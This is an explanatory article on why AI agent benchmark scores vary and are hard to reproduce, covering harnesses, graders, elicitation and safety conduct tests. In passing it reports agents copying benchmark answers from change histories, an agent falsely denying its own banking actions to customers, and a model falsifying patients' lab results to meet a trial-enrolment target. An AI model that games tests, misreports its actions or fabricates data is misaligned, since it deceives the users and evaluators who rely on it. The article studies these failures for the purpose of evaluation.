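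Some differences between harnesses are far too large to be noise. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap of 28.6 points, or about 19 times the larger of the two standard deviations. One run in each harness would have been enough to detect it. The experiment doesn't show what caused the gap, but one possible cause is that nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per attempt and R2E-Gym only 100. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, so the lower limit can't harm every model equally.

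### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Pass@k and pass^k, the probabilities that at least one and that all of k attempts at a task succeed, show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. With N tasks, n recorded attempts at each and xᵢ successes on task i, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − C(n − xᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [C(xᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The task therefore contributes 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, to pass@5. It contributes nothing to pass^5, because fewer than five attempts succeeded.

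At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym has a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, it solves 15.5% of the tasks every time, fails 47.1% every time and has mixed results on the other 37.4%. These results fall between two extremes. If the agent always solved the same tasks, all three measures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%.

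Devstral-2 in nano-agent is more consistent, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that stronger models solve tasks more consistently, but the harness also affects consistency. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 gained 24.9 points when given five attempts instead of one, the largest gain of all 12 settings.

The most useful measure depends on the job. Pass@5 is relevant only if a reliable test can pick out a good solution among five attempts. For an agent that handles refunds without supervision, pass^k is more informative, because customers will notice the failures.

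### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each complete n runs, and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

runs per agent. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the power of the test. With σ = 1.5 points, the median in the experiment, and Δ = 2 points, the formula gives 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. The table covers the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

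| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Running two agents nine times each on SWE-bench Verified takes 9,000 attempts, which many academic groups can't afford. The small run counts in the table are also slightly too low, because the formula assumes that σ is already known, and two runs per agent are too few to estimate it.

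### The choice of tasks

These calculations only cover noise on a fixed set of tasks. If the question is how well an agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, there is a second source of uncertainty, because the benchmark might happen to contain tasks that suit it. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two. In slightly simplified notation,

variance of the score = (B + W/n) / N

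where B is how much the probability of success varies from task to task, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More runs reduce only the second term. More tasks reduce both.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 points from the runs and another 1.5 from the tasks, if the tasks are a random sample and their outcomes in a run are independent. The combined standard error is 2.1 points for a single run and 1.6 for the average of ten. More runs cannot bring it below the 1.5 points that come from the tasks.

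Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. For 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard, the data were not enough to tell which model was better. The models wrote each program in a single reply at a low temperature, so these figures don't apply to agents, which seem to vary more between runs.

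Researchers often mistakenly treat repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks. Five attempts at each of 99 problems then count as 495 results, and the margin of error looks small. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

They recommend using two or three runs to measure the two kinds of variation and spending the rest of the budget on more tasks. This is compatible with the advice to run an agent nine times, which is meant for the narrower question of which agent is better on the existing tasks. Comparing two agents task by task also helps, because much of the difference in difficulty between tasks cancels out.

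### Noise from the grader

SWE-bench's software tests usually give the same verdict on the same code. Other benchmarks use a language model to judge the result, and its verdict can change even if the agent did the same thing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate between repeated judgments was 13.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 0.

GPT-4.1-mini is also the default judge in LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use with 95 tasks. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the same agent on the full set 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The judge writes a new list of criteria for each task before applying it, so it can grade the same work more strictly in one run than in another.

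The paper sometimes attributes this spread to faulty grading alone, but according to its appendix, the agent's own behavior also varied. Measuring the judge's variation alone would have required grading the same trajectories repeatedly.

Part of the variation may have come from something that affected many tasks at once. If the tasks' outcomes were independent, a 95-task benchmark with this average would have a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points, and less if some tasks were reliably easy or hard. The measured 5.4 points may exceed that limit only by chance, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports signs of shared variation at temperature 0 and attributes it to server conditions that affect groups of tasks within a run.

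*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge from the agent. The benchmark has 258 tasks that involve images and tools, and a Claude model judges every attempt by the same five criteria. The table shows the standard deviation over three repetitions.

| Model | Same trajectories, judged again | Whole agent run again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 points | 1.21 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.79 points | 0.70 points |

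Both kinds of variation are much smaller than in LiveMCPBench. The larger number of tasks explains some of this, since it would reduce a standard deviation of 5.4 points to about 3.3. The fixed criteria may explain much of the rest, but the models and tools also differ. Three repetitions are too few for precise figures. For Kimi, the measured variation is smaller when the whole agent is run again than when only the judge is, but the true variation can't be smaller, because running the whole agent again includes the judge's noise.

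A consistent judge can still be too strict or too lenient. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.8% with the usual judge, 53.5% with a Gemini model as judge and 58.5% with a Qwen model. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but anyone comparing scores from different judges could mistake a gap of almost ten points caused by the judges for a difference between agents.

*AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and traced 60.5% of the variance in its overall score to whether the agent passed formal checks of its work, so judges aren't always the main source of noise. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. Developers can also use repeated runs to find tasks that an agent handles unreliably.

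### Mistaking noise for an effect

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, two single runs of an unchanged agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. If someone had edited the system prompt between them, the difference would look like an effect of the edit. The same problem makes small differences in paraphrase tests hard to interpret.

Variation between runs is a bigger problem when developers try many versions. Suppose a developer runs ten wordings of a prompt once each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Even if the wording makes no difference, the best one will score about 2.3 points above the agent's true average. Its advantage will usually shrink or disappear when the developer runs that wording again.

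Comparisons between models have the same weakness. If one model is truly 1 point better than another, the worse one will still come out ahead in about 32% of single-run comparisons. A significance test that compares two single runs task by task doesn't fully solve this. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that its own test treats each outcome as fixed and can't show how much a second run would differ, so the researchers repeated some of their runs.

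The timing of the runs matters too. If a tester runs the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Friday, a model update in between or a slow server on one of those days can look like an effect of the prompt. Adding more runs on each day doesn't fix this. Alternating between the two prompts spreads such changes over both.

Reading the trajectories can also mislead. In the Django example, the agent searched one file in one run and the whole directory in another, with exactly the same prompt. If the same difference appears between runs with an old prompt and a new one, the new wording may not be the cause.

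## Why published agent results are hard to reproduce and compare

Run-to-run variation limits how closely anyone can reproduce an agent's score, even with an identical setup. Setups are rarely identical, and outsiders often can't find out how they differed. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out that companies now announce most comparisons between models in press releases and blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. Across 139 model releases in 2025, 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks. Even when two results come from the same benchmark, the harness often differs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models they were interested in with the same harness.

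To reproduce the 58.0% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored in Claude Code on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, a team has to match the model version, reasoning setting, prompts, tool definitions, harness version, budgets, machines, tasks and grader. Most of these have changed scores by several points in documented cases.

### What a reproduction has to match

#### Model version and reasoning setting

The same model name can refer to different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a name without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, may serve different quantizations (versions with less precise numbers) under one name. Providers also withdraw models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would end access to an older set of models, also called Codex, that many research papers had used, though it later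 kept them available to researchers.

In *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025), Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, changing only the company that hosted each model. Every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off earlier than advertised. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it normally doesn't do, so a careful tester would see smaller differences. The hosts did noticeably worse with the new GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Independent testers therefore run into most of these faults just after a release, when interest in the score is greatest.

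The interface between harness and model can matter even more. The company MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through its own interface than through the standard one.

The settings a tester requests may also fail to reach the service running the model. Epoch AI requested GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning through OpenRouter, but Amazon's hosting service did not receive the correct setting, and the model performed the same at all three. A tester who missed this would conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help. Readers can't correct for an unreported setting by assuming that more reasoning raises scores, because Kapoor and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

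#### Prompts, tools and harness version

Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, each with its own prompt and with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. With a GPT-OSS model, different prompts and temperatures gave scores between 74% and 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions. Agent benchmarks are more sensitive to the setup because the harness supplies tools as well as prompts. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues cite a larger gap on a small subset of the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of those tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness.

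If the team also wants to test another company's model, it may be unable to copy the tool definitions exactly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of optional arguments. In strict mode, OpenAI's interface requires a tool description to mark every argument as required and to allow an empty value for the optional ones. Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual format for describing arguments. The team has to either simplify the tool for every model or write a separate description for each.

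The version of the harness seems to matter less, at least over short periods. DeepSeek's scores hardly varied across four versions of Claude Code. But an old harness may stop working when something it depends on changes. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI removed one option from its interface for the models o3 and o4-mini, which broke several harnesses that used it. They also warn that a harness can fail silently, in which case people blame the model.

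#### Budgets and machines

Time limits can have a large effect, as DeepSeek's results on ProgramBench showed. The effect of memory is less obvious. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system immediately stopped any task that exceeded these amounts, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

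Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six different allowances. The table shows three of them.

| Allowance | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | +6 points |

Fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain, because errors fell by 5.3 points while success rose by 6, and most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. More memory also let the agent use methods that hadn't fit before. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing large data-science packages and, under a strict limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects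 how models rank as well as how high they score.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this. It advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers documented and matched their setups.

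Anthropic's article advises benchmark designers to specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cutoff, close enough together that scores at the two levels don't differ by more than noise. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits the article's author with the method for setting resources in that later version of the benchmark.

#### Tasks and grader

Testers don't always run every task in a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. If an agent solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

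The tasks can change too. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to make version 2.1. Nine had broken because they relied on outside software or websites that had changed, even though the designers had saved a fixed copy of each task's environment. Eight didn't allow enough resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as a database task that specified one dialect of SQL but tested for another.

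Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the agent in the example, gained 12.1 points from these corrections. A team that reran it on version 2.1 with everything else the same could therefore get a score far from the published one. Snorkel AI reports that most of the 14 agents tested on both versions improved, but by different amounts, so adding a fixed number to an old score won't make it comparable to a new one.

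Using the same grader as an earlier study is pointless if the grader can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang and colleagues tested the original grader of their trade-data benchmark. It gave the correct records 0.987 out of 1 and gave invented records the same score. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. The grader checked whether the submission had the right form and agreed with the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the true ones.

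### Faults that look like differences between agents

Errors in a benchmark's tasks remain even when a result is reproduced exactly, because every team runs the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of errors. When a task's expected answer is wrong, an agent fails if it follows the policy correctly and passes if it makes the same mistake as the task's writer. With errors in almost half the tasks, the difference between two agents' scores may be a poor measure of their skill at customer service. Scores that include the faulty tasks also can't be compared with scores that leave them out, although both usually carry the name τ-bench.

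Faulty tasks are especially common among those that no agent solves. When Shi and colleagues collected hard tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest as broken. One rejected task, from SWE-bench Pro, tested for labels and log messages that were not in the instructions. As agents improve, such tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures, and small differences between the best agents may depend on which of them happen to guess the unstated requirements.

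#### Leaked and copied answers

Kapoor and colleagues had to discard their results for one τ-bench harness because the worked examples it shows the model overlapped with the test. They discovered this data leakage only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to analyze the logs. Without that check, the leak would have looked like a benefit of giving an agent worked examples.

An agent can also look up the answers during a test. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, audited trajectories on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Cursor then blocked access to the projects' change histories and restricted internet access.

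| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Looked-up fixes made up about 55 of Opus's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 under the restrictions, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying. Composer lost more, and the gap between the two models grew from 12 points to 19. The restrictions may also have blocked useful documentation, which could explain part of each drop.

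Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from these histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026). OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Copying may account for part of that rise.

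#### Unequal tuning

Researchers who propose a new agent often try many prompts for it and only one for the baseline. The gain from choosing the best prompt then looks like a gain from the new method. The baseline's prompt may also suit the model poorly, as the longer prompts did with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Cho's tests.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple baselines, such as calling a model again when its program failed the example tests, could match elaborate agents on HumanEval at a lower cost. Researchers can compare agents with baselines more fairly by giving both the same number of tuning attempts, on tasks that don't appear in the final test, but this takes extra work on a method they hope to beat.

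### Comparing models and comparing agents

The purpose of a comparison determines what a tester has to hold constant. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between comparing models and comparing complete agents, and use motor racing as an analogy. Engineers can compare two engines on a test bench under identical loads, but a race compares whole cars, so a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better.

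| | Comparing models | Comparing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, context handling, retries | The same for every model | Each developer's own choice |
| Tasks, environment and grader | The same | The same |
| Limits on time and money | The same | The same |
| What a higher score supports | This model is better in this harness | This agent is better under these rules |

Zhang and colleagues report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of each other. Comparing the 55.4% with the other models' scores in the standard harness would give Opus a lead of roughly ten points, most of it due to the harness. The 55.4% is still a valid result for the complete product, which is Opus running in Claude Code.

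Testers evaluating a model can vary the system prompt to check whether a result is robust. When they evaluate a complete agent, however, the system prompt is part of what they are testing, so changing it produces a different agent and is not a robustness test. Zhu and colleagues therefore want leaderboards to rank models and agents separately.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### One harness for every model

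The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in the same harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, does this with Terminus-2. This approach costs no more than an ordinary evaluation, and probably less than building a separate harness for each model.

Critics object that no harness is neutral, because a developer may have trained its model on tools that the shared harness lacks. Results from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks on which Shi and colleagues ran nine models, partly support this objection. GPT-5.5 did much better in Codex than in Terminus-2, while Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse in Claude Code (6.1%) than in Terminus-2 (8.5%). Running both models in Terminus-2 would therefore halve GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi, from 21.9 points to 11.0. But the top five models ranked in the same order either way.

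Zhu and colleagues reply that a shared harness has to be the same for every model but doesn't have to be neutral, and that testers have to report the result as holding in that harness. They add that developers can still get credit for a better harness in a separate ranking of agents.

The reply is logically sound, since a claim limited to one harness can be true even if another harness would reverse the result. But such a claim is less helpful to someone who plans to use the model in a different harness, and leaderboard readers tend to forget that it applies to only one. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best current agents can do.

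#### Several harnesses

A factorial evaluation, which runs every model in every harness, shows directly whether the models' ranking depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum of two models and two harnesses. They also recommend reporting how often two models swap places in the ranking when the harness changes. Their own evaluation had several such swaps, though chance could explain many of them.

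The cost of an evaluation grows with the number of harnesses. Testing eight models with three attempts at each of 500 tasks takes 12,000 attempts in one harness and 48,000 in four. At about a dollar per attempt, roughly what Shi and colleagues paid in their large evaluation, the three additional harnesses would cost $36,000. Smaller grids cost much less. Shi and colleagues estimate that all 18 combinations of model and harness on Harbor-Index cost about $2,100 in total, but one attempt at each of 82 tasks can reveal only large differences.

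A two-by-two grid also shows little about harnesses in general. Even if two models rank the same in both harnesses, a third harness could reverse their order. The method works best when testers choose harnesses that people use, or that differ in one feature the testers want to understand.

#### A disclosure card

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a harness card. It would describe the machine and budgets, the tools, context handling, the control loop and retries, the logs, output checks, and permission rules. Filling in a card takes almost no computing, and the card would give a team trying to reproduce a score a place to start.

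Disclosure doesn't make two scores comparable, however. If two cards differ in eight entries, a reader can't tell which of them caused the difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also pick whichever harness makes its model look best and disclose it honestly. Companies may also be unwilling to publish details of a commercial product.

A card may leave out a detail that affects the results, because nobody knows in advance which details will. Terminal-Bench 2.0 published the memory limit for each task but not how strictly to enforce it, and Anthropic's scores didn't match the published ones.

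#### Several prompt wordings

Testing more than one wording makes it less likely that a single unlucky prompt determines the result. This needn't require extra runs if the tester already planned to repeat the test, since five runs can each use a different wording. The average then reflects variation from both wording and chance, but the tester can't tell how much came from each without running every wording several times. In either case, someone has to check that the rewritten prompts still describe the same task.

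The tester should also choose the wordings before seeing any scores and report the average score across them. Keeping the best wording for each model would reintroduce unequal tuning, because a developer who tried more wordings would get a higher score.

#### Released trajectories

Published trajectories let outsiders check a result without paying to run the agent again. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of 21,730 attempts, which had cost about $40,000 to produce. They found that some agents had searched online for the benchmark's answers and others had used the wrong credit card to book a flight, which success rates alone would not have revealed. Researchers can also apply a corrected grader to old attempts, as long as the logs contain everything the grader needs.

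Few people have time to read thousands of long logs, so researchers usually have a language model read them. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the causes of failure in 6,028 trajectories, but its agreement with human labels was only moderate (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Publishing the logs is also risky because they contain the tasks and often the solutions, which may end up in the training data of later models.

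#### Shared infrastructure

Without a common format, a group that wants to run 22 agents on 80 benchmarks may have to write 1,760 separate connections. If each agent and benchmark connects to one shared system instead, the group needs only 102. Shi and colleagues adapted more than 80 benchmarks to one such system, Harbor, which grew out of Terminal-Bench. They used 54 of these benchmarks to compare models and harnesses, which took about 300,000 trajectories and cost more than $300,000.

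Moving a benchmark to a new system can change its scores by several points, so each adaptation is checked with a parity test. The same agent, with the same model, prompts and settings, runs on both the original benchmark and the adapted one, normally three times each. The adaptation passes if the two average scores agree to within their standard errors.

These tests are the closest thing to a systematic replication of agent benchmarks, and they often revealed problems in the originals. Shi and colleagues write that published results often cannot be reproduced from the released code. They found reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests, graders that gave different results from run to run, and leaderboard entries produced with code that differed from the public version. In SWE-bench Pro, for example, 15 reference solutions were invalid and nine more tasks timed out.

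Passing a parity test is fairly weak evidence that two versions are equivalent. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the allowed margin is two standard errors, a real difference of 2 points would usually pass. Some tests also use only part of a benchmark to save money, such as 100 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, which makes small differences even harder to detect.

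A shared system can also spread its faults to everyone who uses it. In all four tasks from the benchmark GAIA2 that reached human review, Harbor's adaptation never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time, whatever it did. CAIS found several problems in Harbor during its first large runs and contributed fixes. A shared system makes such fixes available to all its users, but a corrected version produces new scores, and the old ones stay in circulation.

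Zhu and colleagues suggest rerunning a few of the same agents on the old and new versions after every change to a benchmark. If all the scores move by about the same amount and the ranking holds, the two sets of results can form one series. Otherwise, the two versions should count as separate benchmarks. By that standard, the uneven gains between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 are a reason not to mix their scores in one table.

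## What this means for tests of dangerous capabilities and conduct

Developers and government institutes also test agents to judge whether a model is safe to release. A capability test measures whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. A conduct test measures how the model behaves when it has a chance to break a rule.

A capability test with a weak harness can miss an ability that someone else later brings out with a better one. In a conduct test, a model may behave well with the tester's prompt and badly with a customer's. Ordinary benchmark scores may not reveal such a difference. For example, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it could leave code unchanged made it much less likely to edit code that already worked, but hardly affected how many open bugs it solved.

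### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods including prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize each other. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would.

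A success in these tests is more informative than a failure. If an agent breaks into a test network, the model can do so in at least one setup. If it fails, the cause could be the model, the prompt, the tools or the time limit. The relevant quantity is the highest true success rate across all the setups an attacker might use, but a tester can only look for the highest among the setups tried so far. Trying another setup can raise the maximum for the tried setups but never lower it.

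### METR's comparison of harnesses

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked whether its own general-purpose harnesses caused it to underestimate the ability of leading models. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models.

The comparison used time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, evaluators run the model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve such as

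success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Of METR's two harnesses, ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, other copies propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, the harness that seemed better for each model. It then ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

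Neither difference was statistically significant. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A shortage of tokens could have lowered the commercial harnesses' scores. Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR plotted how the agents would have scored with smaller budgets, counting runs still unfinished at each budget as failures. For Opus in Claude Code, the curve had not clearly leveled off, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

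This is good evidence that METR had not missed a large gain from two popular products. Either harness could still be considerably better than the other, because bootstrap samples can split almost evenly despite a sizable difference if the estimates are imprecise. The result may also depend on the tasks, since GPT-5.5 scored five points higher in Codex than in a general harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

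The result also doesn't rule out a better harness. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 addressed a user who didn't exist. In a task that limited queries, Opus in Claude Code several times used up most of them running a script that didn't print the results. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, could improve performance moderately. Automated harness design has produced large gains on some benchmarks, though usually from a very simple starting point.

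### How much elicitation is enough

Published guidance on elicitation describes good practice but doesn't give a clear point at which to stop. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommended at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, but called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Elsewhere, METR (2024) warned that even after some effort, it may be unclear whether different circumstances would bring out much stronger capabilities.

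Following a checklist, researchers at the AI Security Institute run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They also consider what attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power could do.

Testers can reasonably aim to match the effort they expect from a particular attacker. A test meant to cover amateurs need not include a harness that takes experts months to build. But the effort testers need to match can increase after the model's release, because someone may publish that harness for anyone to use. If the model's weights are public, attackers can also keep improving their methods for years.

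It also helps to check whether a larger budget still raises the score, as METR did with tokens. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not reached the model's limit. The AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that raising the usual caps on compute changed both the measured capability of agents and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A score that levels off is less conclusive, because it shows only that more of the same resource doesn't help. The model could still do better with a tool it wasn't given.

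Testers should rerun the best setup before reporting its success rate, as they should with the best of several prompts. Rerunning matters less if the question is whether the model can do the task at all, because one genuine success shows that it can. An attacker who can easily retry also may not need a high success rate.

### Banking rules in five harnesses

A conduct test has a different aim, because a bank needs to know how the system it actually uses will behave, rather than how well the model can behave at its best. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated bank with a 40-section manual that paraphrases EU rules on matters such as credit withdrawals and unauthorized payments. Four open-weight models handled the same 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses:

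- *Pipeline* looks up the relevant facts in advance, and the model returns a list of actions and a message.
- *Tool loop* lets the model call one tool at a time, with the whole manual in its prompt.
- *Search* is the same loop, but the model has to search for the relevant parts of the manual.
- *Long memory* adds 80 harmless entries of customer history to the loop.
- *Reviewer* adds a second copy of the model that approves or blocks each message and each action that would change something.

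A program checked the executed actions and the messages. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| Tool loop | 84.6 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Search | 89.7 | 87.8 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Long memory | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 91.7 |
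| Reviewer | 92.9 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| Gap between best and worst | 8.3 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 3.8 |

Qwen ranks first with the reviewer and last with search. A bank that tested it only with the reviewer, then switched to search to save space in the prompt, would end up using the lowest-ranked of the four models. The margins between neighboring models are small, though, and Huyut treats the changes in rank as a warning rather than a precise ordering.

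It is less certain that the effect of the harness differs between models. The test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, so if each harness had the same effect on every model, chance would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time. When the variance in the table is split as in the earlier factorial studies, the model accounts for 25%, the harness for 33% and their interaction for 42%. But the interaction's share includes chance variation, because each pair of model and harness ran each case only once.

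The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse legitimate requests more often. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because it miscounted days in the same way as the agent. Ordinary code would be a better check for such rules.

Tests that score only the conversation can also miss violations. In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, two judge models agreed that the agent had falsely denied its action to the customer. For example, an agent might process a late withdrawal and then write that the deadline had passed, which would look like a correct refusal. The exact share is uncertain because the customer's scripted reply assumed a refusal and may have prompted the denial.

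The models were moderately sized and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models might make fewer date errors and respond differently to the harness.

#### Small averages and large effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) seems to contradict the banking study. Across six models and four safety benchmarks, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. These benchmarks consist of questions on topics such as social bias and truthfulness, rather than long tasks.

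A factor that explains only a small share of the variance can still have an effect that matters. One harness, which split each question into parts for separate model calls, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. If 70% of all answers are safe, the variance of a single outcome, scored 0 or 1, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If one of four setups scores 7.3 points lower than the rest, the variance between setups is 0.073² × 3/16, or about 0.001, which is about 0.5% of the total.

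The average hides even larger differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the same harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This is partly because the harness usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, which changed the test as well as the agent.

### Rewording the goal or the rule

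Conduct can also change a lot when only the text changes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database.

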